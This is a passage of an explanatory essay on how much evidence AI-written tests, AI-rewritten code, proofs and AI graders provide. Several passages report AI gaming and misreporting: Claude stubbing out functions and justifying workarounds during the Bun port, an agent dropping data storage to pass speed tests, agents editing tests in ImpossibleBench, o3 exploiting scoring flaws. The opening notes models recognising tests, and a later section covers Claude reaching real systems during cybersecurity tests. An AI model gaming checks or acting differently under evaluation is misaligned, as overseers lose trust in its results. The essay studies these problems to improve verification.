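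This reply is convincing for precautions, where one bad result is often reason enough to act. It is weaker when a company wants to rely on good results, because the model may have recognised the tests. Recognition can also distort comparisons between models. Evaluators can use a flawed test to rank two models only if the flaw affects both about equally, and a newer model may be better at recognising tests.

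Cotra argues that it is premature to discuss "verifying" safety cases, because companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks it is more important for companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence about the risk, and to publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can form their own judgement. How much is published can also affect how strong a case looks. When Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its *Risk Report*, they came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

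## AI-written tests: when the expected answer is copied from the code

AI models also write tests for ordinary software. An ordinary program does not recognise these tests and behave better during them, but the test oracle, which supplies the expected answer, may be unreliable for another reason. A model that reads the program before writing a test may take the expected answer from the program, in which case the test checks only that the program does what it already does.

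Tests whose expected answers are copied from the code can reasonably serve as regression tests, which developers run after each change to check whether they have altered behaviour they meant to keep. However, these tests are not evidence that the program's current behaviour is correct.

### A five-line example

Suppose an infusion pump must stop for any air bubble of 1.0 mL or more, and a programmer writes this function:

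```python
def must_stop(bubble_ml):
    limit = 1.0
    if bubble_ml > limit:
        return True
    return False
```

The third line should use `>=`. As written, the code keeps the pump running when a bubble is exactly 1.0 mL. An AI model given only this code cannot detect the mistake. It may work out that the function returns False at the 1.0 mL limit and write a test that expects False, which then passes.

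When a programmer later corrects the line, that test fails, which wrongly suggests that the correction broke something. Such a test is fault-enforcing, meaning it passes on faulty code and fails once someone corrects the fault. The table compares this test with three others of the same function.

| Test | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mL, expects a stop | fails | passes | Fault-revealing |
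| 1.0 mL, expects no stop | passes | fails | Fault-enforcing |
| 2.0 mL, expects a stop | passes | passes | Weak |
| 0.5 mL, expects a stop | fails | fails | Invalid |

Many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the code under test. If it fails, they discard it or ask the model to revise it. This removes invalid tests, but it also removes every fault-revealing test, however good the model is, because such a test has to fail on the faulty code. Only weak and fault-enforcing tests remain. In this example, those two tests run every line of the function, so a coverage report would show full line coverage.

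A generator that copies the expected answers from the code will produce passing tests whether the program is correct or faulty. The passes therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means they provide almost no evidence that the program is correct.

### Fault-enforcing tests in three Python projects

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens in three widely used Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers had already accepted, and treated the accepted code as correct.

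They then created 60,780 mutants by making small edits, such as swapping a comparison or altering a constant, in or near the functions that each pull request had changed. They discarded any mutant that the project's own tests detected, since developers would probably not have accepted it. Some of the remaining mutants behaved exactly like the original and so contained no fault. To remove these, the researchers showed a model the original and mutated functions together, and kept a mutant only if the model could write a test in eight attempts or fewer that told the two apart.

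For each remaining mutant, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote a regression test. It was given the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers kept tests that still failed after six turns, which an ordinary generator would have discarded, to see how many revealed the fault.

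| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

The exact rates are uncertain because results vary widely between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for fault-enforcing tests runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But in every project, the interval for fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the one for fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

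In one SciPy example, the mutation reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with default values raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. A reviewer who knows what the tested function is for might find some of these tests suspicious.

The researchers next put each fault into later versions of the same project and ran its test again. By the end of the history they studied, up to 49 pull requests later, 83% to 91% of the tests were still fault-enforcing. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault. A test of one function usually keeps giving the same result until someone changes that function, so this persistence is not very surprising. Some of the faults would still have been exposed by other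 tests. Tests written by developers later failed on 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

Faults can also build up. In 246 simulated histories, Charoosaei and colleagues added at most one fault and its test with each pull request, until some versions contained 24 faults at once. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still in the code had a test enforcing them, while the project's own tests demonstrably caught only 14% to 30%. Each time someone fixes one of these enforced faults, a test fails, and a developer has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong. A team that accepts generated tests without checking them could face a lot of this work. The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test, so it does not estimate how many faults a real project collects.

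### What the percentages do and do not measure

The 8% to 17% applies only to code that already contains a fault. If 1 change in 20 contained a fault like these, fault-enforcing tests would make up less than 1% of generated tests. The faults were artificial, and the researchers chose ones that the existing tests missed but a model could detect. Real mistakes, such as choosing the wrong algorithm, may be harder to detect.

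The gap between fault-enforcing and fault-revealing tests is large partly because the model spent up to six turns trying to make each test pass. A generator that reported failures to a developer might reveal more faults. The study also used only one small model. A stronger model might notice more faults by itself, but Charoosaei and colleagues suggest it might also be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test.

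A model could detect every fault in the final set of mutants when it was given the correct function beside the faulty one. Haiku 4.5 did not have the correct function when it later wrote its regression tests, which suggests that at least part of its difficulty came from lacking the right answer.

### How reading the code changes the expected answer

Keeping failing tests would not be enough to solve the problem, because the code can still influence the expected answers the model writes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied this with five models on three collections of Python tasks. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task. The researchers discarded solutions that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest. The model then wrote tests and could repair a test only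 if it would not run, so a test that failed on the faulty code could remain.

Tests that the model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Giving the model both the description and the code was little better than giving it only the code, which suggests that it based its tests mainly on the code when it had both. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not eliminate the difference in detection rates.

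Writing more tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to check its work and 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage did not explain the difference, which probably lies in the expected answers. Tests written from the description detected more faults even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others. On one collection of tasks, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than a full description accompanied by the code.

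Even when tests detect 25% of faulty programs, a pass is only weak evidence that a program is correct. If correct programs always pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, which would raise an evaluator's confidence in the program from 50% to 57%. For tests that detect 14%, the ratio is about 1.16, and confidence would rise from 50% to 54%. These figures are for short programs with faults that the researchers chose because they were hard to find. A pass would be stronger evidence if the faults were easier to find.

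An experiment on real bugs seems at first to contradict this. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 bugs from open-source Java projects, gave two older models a test that triggered each bug, and had them fill in the expected result, which had been removed. The completed test failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one 41% of the time when the models saw only the test, 40% when they also saw the faulty method, and 54% when they saw the whole class.

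However, seeing more code also helped the models write tests that compiled. The share that compiled rose from 49% with only the test to 59% with the method and 76% with the class. Among the tests that compiled, the success rate was about 83% with only the test, 68% with the method and 70% with the class. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tests that compiled may not have been equally difficult in each group. It is consistent with the idea that code helps a model write a test that compiles but can lead it to the wrong expected answer. All these success rates are much higher than 25%, partly because the models already had an input that triggered the bug.

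### Writing the expected answer before the code

The most direct remedy is to derive expected answers from the requirements before the model sees any code. DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, already covers the first half of this rule by having testers derive expected results from requirements. An easy way to apply the rule to an AI model is to start a new conversation that contains only the requirement.

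In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) studied how developers had fixed ten real bugs in a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the correct behaviour for each. Five models then wrote programs to calculate the expected results from these requirements, without seeing the library's code or any examples. Ma and Eisty compared the results with those of a reference oracle they had written from the same requirements. Average agreement ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. For four of the five models, the results matched the requirements 2 to 3 percentage points more often than they matched the library itself.

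The conditions of this pilot study were favourable because the people who wrote the requirements already knew the fix, and therefore which details mattered. In an ordinary project, the requirement might not mention the case where the program fails. Even the best model was wrong about 11% of the time, which could mean roughly 11 false alarms in 100 tests of a correct program.

False alarms are the main drawback of this approach and the reason generators discard failing tests. In the study of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, every program contained a fault, but only 11% to 14% of the tests that still failed after six turns revealed it. The rest were invalid. A generator that was not trying to make its tests pass might do better, but most failures would probably still not be real faults.

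*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, finds the same imbalance across the field. Feedback from compiling and running the tests helps models write ones that execute, but getting the expected results right remains an open challenge.

One way to reduce false alarms is to let the model choose the inputs but get the expected answers from another source. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote scripts to generate inputs, another checked that the inputs were valid, and solutions written by people supplied the expected outputs. Most new software has no trusted solution to compare with, but an older program, a published table or a physical law may supply some of the answers.

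### Separate authors can make the same mistake

A model that never sees the code can still repeat the mistake in it. If a pump requirement is written as "stop for bubbles over the limit of 1.0 mL", one model might write `>` in the code and another might write a test whose expected result at exactly 1.0 mL is no stop, although the engineer meant the pump to stop at the limit too. Using separate models for the code and the tests helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

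*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. The majority voting that Butler and Finelli examined works best if they do. Twenty-seven people at two universities each wrote the same program from one specification, without communicating. The program analysed radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

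The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independent programs would have. A later analysis found that a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations, accounted for most of the joint failures. Some supporters of the method objected to the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that the experiment tested one hypothesis, that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show that using several versions is useless.

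In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the same kind of entry test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that enclosed three points on the radar. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points are almost in a line. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different companies' agents or other tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

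Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the average for single programs would have been about 173 without it. When two programs in a group had made the same mistake about circles, they outvoted the correct one.

These results matter for testing because a test's expected answer is, in effect, the output of a second program. If an AI made the same mistake about circles when writing the test, the faulty code would pass.

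Nogueira and colleagues found shared failures across a wider range of tasks, using 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and this rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the model made more difference than changing the language or the wording of the prompt.

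Models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing both models with better ones may reduce mistakes without making the remaining mistakes more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3.

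If two models each misread 5% of requirements and share half of their mistakes, both will misread the same requirement at least 2.5% of the time, ten times the 0.25% expected if their mistakes were independent. Using a second company's model to write the tests is still worthwhile, but an assurance case should not multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models are wrong.

### Scoring tests on mutants

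To judge a set of tests before anyone relies on it, a tool can make many mutants of the program, run the tests on each and report the share of mutants they detect, known as the mutation score. The mutation score is a stricter measure than coverage. In the study of the three Python projects, 41% to 70% of generated tests ran the changed lines but could not distinguish the faulty code from the correct code.

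However, a mutation score measures how sensitive tests are to changes in the program, and a sensitive test can still expect the wrong answer. In the faulty pump function, one obvious mutant replaces `>` with `>=`, which makes the program correct. The fault-enforcing test fails on this mutant, so the tool counts the mutant as detected and raises the score. A team that selected tests by mutation score alone could therefore favour tests that enforce faults.

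The score is more useful when a person decides which behaviour is right. For each mutant that the tests detect, a tool could show a reviewer an input for which the original code and the mutant give different results, such as a bubble of exactly 1.0 mL, and ask which result is correct. The reviewer would need to know the requirement, but not understand the whole test. Meta has combined mutants with human judgement in a simpler way. Charoosaei and colleagues describe a model there that writes tests to detect mutants representing particular problems, and an evaluation that includes whether engineers accept the tests.

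### Review and the argument for each test

Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check each expected value against the specification or the description of the change, not the program's current output. Running the code to check the test would only repeat the model's mistake. They simulated a developer who accepts every test unchecked, so their results do not measure how many fault-enforcing tests a careful reviewer would catch. Models can produce tests much faster than people can read them, so a team with limited time could start by reviewing tests at the boundaries of a requirement and tests that expect an error. If a team relies on tests that nobody has reviewed, the generator needs something like the tool qualification that aviation requires.

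Reviewers could work faster if each test included the source of its expected answer. In *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation*, Enoiu and Feldt (2026) propose attaching a short "test design argument" to every generated test. This argument is a small assurance case for a single test, with four parts: the goal the test serves, the reason it is needed, the claim it is meant to support and the evidence a reviewer can inspect.

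One of their examples comes from reactor-protection software. The test sets a monitored signal to −56, below its safe range, and expects a trip. The claim is that the controller trips when the temperature is below the threshold. The reason given for the test is that the threshold is critical to safety and needs a test at its boundary. The evidence includes the requirement number and the execution logs. In another example, two fault signals occur together near the boundary, a combination the specification does not cover. The reason given for that test is that similar combinations caused trouble in a related project. A reviewer can see from the argument that the second test explores a gap in the specification rather than checking a known requirement.

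For the pump, the model would have to cite evidence for its claim that the pump should keep running at 1.0 mL. If it could cite only the code or a passing run, the reviewer would know that the expected answer had no independent support. If it cited the requirement, the reviewer could read that one sentence and see that it contradicts the claim. The argument would also help later, when a correction to the code makes the test fail and a developer has to decide whether to trust the test or the corrected code.

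A model can also invent a convincing reason for a wrong answer, and if it has misread the requirement, its argument will rest on that misreading. Enoiu and Feldt acknowledge that such arguments may be wrong, and they have not yet evaluated the method on the output of AI assistants. The evidence field is probably the most valuable part, because a reviewer can check a quoted requirement without trusting the model's reasoning. A useful trial would give reviewers the same fault-enforcing tests with and without these arguments, and measure how many of those tests they reject and how many correct tests they reject by mistake.

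## AI-rewritten programs: an existing test suite as the judge

Developers who have an AI model rewrite a working program usually already have tests for it. Because these tests predate the new code, nobody could have copied the expected answers from it. A rewrite usually aims at equivalence, meaning that the new program does whatever the old one did, including its faults. A test that enforces an old fault is therefore valid evidence of equivalence, but not of correctness.

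### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and their mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), reports that up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days of May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

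Bun's existing test suite was the standard for judging the rewrite. Its tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and run on Bun as a user's program would, so the same tests could check both versions. If they had been in Zig, they would have needed translating too, and the translator could have made the same mistake in a test and in the program. Sumner does not say who first wrote the tests, or whether AI tools wrote some of them. For a claim that the two versions are equivalent, who wrote the tests matters less than whether they existed before the rewrite.

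On Debian Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

Besides the tests, two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but released a block of memory while a library was still using it. Sumner also read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig. But the reviewing copies were the same model that wrote the code, so they probably shared some of its blind spots.

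By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, 19 regressions had come to light, and the team had fixed them all. Sumner describes four.

| What went wrong | What it took to expose the fault |
|---|---|
| Live reloading of a web page failed | A release build, a React project of a certain kind, and a change to a reloaded file |
| Reading a text crashed the program | Text in the UTF-16 format with an odd number of bytes |
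| Bun ran out of room for filenames | More than 270,272 long filenames, where the old limit was 8.4 million |
| A stray "r" appeared after package names | An interactive update that printed the names as links |

Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The reloading fault is an example. In Zig, an instruction inside an assertion (a check that something is true) runs in every version of the program, but the Rust assertion that Claude chose is removed from release versions, along with any instruction inside it. The Zig program could not have had this fault, so its developers had no reason to test for it.

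Bun's Rust version was still a preview in July, but Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had used it since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the preview's version number in his own copy of the tool. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. This is good evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code relies on, but little evidence about the rest.

### What the old tests could detect

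Unlike tests copied from the new code, Bun's tests could fail, and many did. Two days after the team first ran the whole suite on its build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The many early failures show that the suite is sensitive to mistakes in translation.

The formula used for Sizewell B can't turn these passes into a failure rate, because developers choose tests to cover features and past bugs, not to follow an operational profile. If the 60,624 tests were independent random samples of what users do, the formula would put the chance of failure below about 1 in 20,000 at 95% confidence.

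The old program also shows how much the suite could miss. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. One leaked about 3 MB of memory every time Bun packaged a project within a running program. After 2,000 such builds, the Zig version was using 6.7 GB and the Rust version 0.6 GB. A test that packages a project once and inspects the result would pass on both versions.

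Speed has to be measured separately, because a new version that was 20% slower could have passed almost all the same tests. In Sumner's benchmarks, the new version was 2% to 5% faster. Security is harder still to judge from tests, because a program can return the right answer while corrupting its own memory, and attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never send. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not enforce all its rules about memory. After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program generated inputs to find crashes. Bun's parsers had handled 100 billion of these inputs by July, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

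An old test can also fail because the new program is better. One of Bun's tests used a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack space and could read the file, so the test failed. Somebody then had to decide whether the error was behaviour worth keeping or an old limitation.

### GitHub's gradual replacement

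GitHub used AI to rewrite its Copilot runtime in Rust, replacing the old program in stages. The runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, argues that a rewrite of this size was too expensive before AI agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust.

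*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team moved one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so users never had to switch to an entirely new program at once. A fault in a new component could show up in real use within days, while most of the program was still old, and developers would know where to look, whereas Bun's developers had to search a million new lines. However, the early releases mixed old and new code, so their record is weaker evidence about the finished program, in which Rust components depend on one another.

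Human review covered only part of either program. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, credits Toub's teammates with reviewing the work, but stresses that no human read all 800,000 lines. The port took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. If that was 120 hours, reading every line would have meant reading more than 6,000 lines an hour, with no time left for other work. Most of the evidence therefore had to come from the tests and the releases.

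### When passing becomes the goal

The Bun team ran its tests repeatedly and had Claude correct whatever failed. This is good practice, but it makes the final pass weaker evidence that the port is correct. Suppose a port starts with ten faults, and the suite has an independent 50% chance of detecting each one. If the developers ran the suite only once, at the end, the port would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so a pass would be strong evidence that it did not have that many faults. If they ran the suite after every change and corrected every failure, the port would eventually pass with about five faults left that the suite cannot detect.

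The corrections improve the port, but the final pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the port began with ten faults or none, because both kinds of port eventually pass. To learn about the remaining five faults, the developers need new tests, as the testers did after each correction at Sizewell B. Even a new suite with a 30% chance of detecting each fault would reveal at least one of the five 83% of the time.

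This loss of value can happen without cheating, but an agent that aims only to pass can make it much worse. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the parts of Bun compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed the tests, presumably because none checked that the data was still there later.

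Experiments show that it is not rare for AI agents to pass tests by disobeying their instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions, for example by editing a test or writing a special case for its input. On one set of tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated the cheating.

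METR found a similar pattern in 2025 when it tested o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The model exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR attributed most of the difference to o3 being able to read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. How much a pass shows therefore depends on the agent's access to the tests as well as their quality, and it shows less if the agent could read or edit them.

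Solutions can also pass by accident because the tests are weak. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark that gives agents reported problems from open-source Python projects and runs the projects' own tests on the proposed fixes. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated additional tests and found 345 fixes that the benchmark had wrongly accepted. Correcting the errors affected 24% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a version whose problems people had screened for quality. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared accepted fixes with the developers' own and found that about 30% behaved differently on some input. Of the differing fixes they inspected by hand, 29% were certainly wrong, which suggests that at least 8% of accepted fixes were wrong.

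Tests also don't check everything maintainers care about. In a 2026 METR study, project maintainers said they would not merge roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style or readability rather than faults, so that figure overstates how often a passing fix is wrong.

One remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison describes how StrongDM's agents write both the code and its tests. Such an agent can pass by writing a test that simply asserts "true". StrongDM therefore uses separate scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. The scenarios stay informative only while the agent gets little feedback from them.

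### Running the old and new programs together

Wang and colleagues found wrong fixes through differential testing, which compares two programs. A generator produces inputs, both programs run on each one, and a tool reports any difference. The old program is the test oracle, so nobody has to write expected answers.

Bun's fault with UTF-16 text is a small example. UTF-16 uses two bytes for most characters, and a two-byte mark at the start of the text can identify the format. The table shows the bytes after that mark.

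| Bytes | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 48 00 69 00 | "Hi" | "Hi" |
| 48 00 69 00 21 | "Hi" | crash |

The old program ignored the stray byte at the end. Somebody has to think of text with an odd number of bytes to write an ordinary test for this, but a differential test needs only a generator that varies the length. If each input is equally likely to have an odd or even length, the chance that ten inputs all miss the fault is 1 in 1,024.

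The generator must still be programmed to put the mark first. Two random bytes match a particular mark once in 65,536 attempts, so random inputs would take about 131,000 attempts on average to expose the fault. Generators work best when they are designed around what real inputs look like. If ignoring the stray byte was a mistake in the original program, a faithful port would repeat it and the comparison would show no difference.

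Intended changes cause the opposite problem. Bun's new version fixes 128 bugs, so it differs from the old one in each of those cases, and a person or another oracle has to decide which version is right. Results that depend on the time or on random numbers will also differ harmlessly unless the testers control those inputs.

Anthropic relied on such comparisons when it moved its Messages API, the service through which customers' programs reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers, so the company checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Claude wrote the first version of the main request path in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that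 checking took months and that the move cut processor use by 70%.

### Random programs as tests of compilers

Compilers suit differential testing especially well. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and different compilers for the same language should produce programs that behave the same way. Testers can generate a random program, compile it with three compilers and compare what the compiled programs print. If two print 7 and the third prints 9, the third compiler is probably at fault. The random program must avoid operations the language leaves undefined, since compilers may legitimately treat those differently.

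The best-known generator of this kind is Csmith. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used it to find and report more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested, including mature ones with large test suites, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

Developers have begun to test AI-written compilers with similar comparisons. Early in 2026, agents helped to port the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript compiler from C++ to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. A developer chose what to port and in what order. The port required "byte-for-byte identical output from both pipelines", according to an account that Willison quotes. The developers compared the compiler's internal representation of each program as well as the final instructions, so a later stage could not mask an error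 in an earlier one. They reported no regressions, but an exact match is evidence only for the programs they compiled.

In the same month, Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, with no predecessor to match. Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, reported that the compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build the Linux operating system. To locate faults, the agents compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the system failed to start, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of the files it compiled. Despite these test results, the compiler's programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. Outside users soon found that on some computers the compiler could not compile the few lines that print "Hello, world", because it failed to find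 a standard file. The test suites covered the language thoroughly but not the range of computers people would install the compiler on.

### Proofs and what they prove

The C compiler CompCert did unusually well when tested with Csmith. Its developers have proved mathematically that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found mistranslations in parts the proof did not cover, but none in the proved parts.

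Writing a proof about software used to take experts years, and AI models now do much of this work. An untrustworthy model can still produce a trustworthy proof, because a separate program checks each step. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics and software, that checker is a small core program called the kernel. It rejects any step that does not follow from the rules, even if the model is trying to deceive its user. Retrying until the check passes weakens the evidence from a test suite, but it does no harm here because a false statement should never pass, however many attempts the model makes.

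Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete Lean proof of the theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely by itself. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take about 13 working years. A mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proof can instead read the final statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions.

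The same approach now works on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes important software, so these bugs had survived a great deal of random testing. The proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't require trusting the compiler, but a library that satisfies a security property can still calculate the wrong answer.

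The remaining doubt is therefore about the statement being proved. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude describe a piece of the company's software in Lean. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They welcome the result, but point out that a checked proof applies only to its own model of the software and its specification. If the same AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, it can misunderstand the program in all three, and Lean's kernel will still accept a valid proof about a model or specification that doesn't match the program.

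Even a specification that is easy to read can leave out something important. Lorica describes lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for all data and every compression level

To avoid losing data, users need decompression to recover the original file every time, and no finite number of tests could establish that it does. But a program that returns its input unchanged, both when compressing and when decompressing, also meets this requirement, and it saves no space. Requiring the output to follow the standard compressed format would not guarantee any savings, because the format allows blocks of uncompressed data. Nor can anyone prove that the output is always smaller. There are fewer short files than long ones, so a method that shrank every file would have to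 turn two different files into the same one, and could not recover both. To find out how much space the program saves, its developers have to run it on the kinds of files that people compress.

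## AI graders: verdicts from a judge with an unknown error rate

Deciding whether an AI model behaved badly during a ten-hour task requires judgement, unlike measuring the size of a compressed file. Developers now have far more records of such tasks than people can read, so they rely on graders, which are AI models that act as the test oracle and flag apparent failures. Graders also make mistakes, so a clean verdict is weak evidence until someone knows how many failures the grader misses.

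In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached real systems. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six of the runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). An AI agent decided where to look, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. It disclosed that incident on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

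Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

The search in July missed the fourth incident because it never reached the right transcripts, so even a perfect grader would not have caught it. The wider search could miss an incident at any of three stages. The transcript might be missing from the collection, the first scan might not flag it, or Claude might read it and see nothing wrong. If each stage catches 90% of the incidents that reach it, the whole search catches only about 73%.

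### What "no other cases" supports

Let p be the true failure rate, and let s be the share of true failures that the grader catches. Suppose that the cases are independent and that people discard any false alarms. The chance that the grader catches no failures in n cases is then (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

The formula from Sizewell B applies here with n × s in place of n, where n is the number of graded cases and s is the fraction of failures the grader catches. If a grader catches a tenth of all failures, 10,000 graded cases provide only as much evidence as 1,000 perfectly graded ones.

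| Share of failures the grader catches | Upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 cases with none found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| Unknown | No useful bound |

The share of real failures that the grader catches, s, could be close to zero if nobody has measured it. A grader that catches nothing will report no failures even if every case fails, and grading another million cases would not change that.

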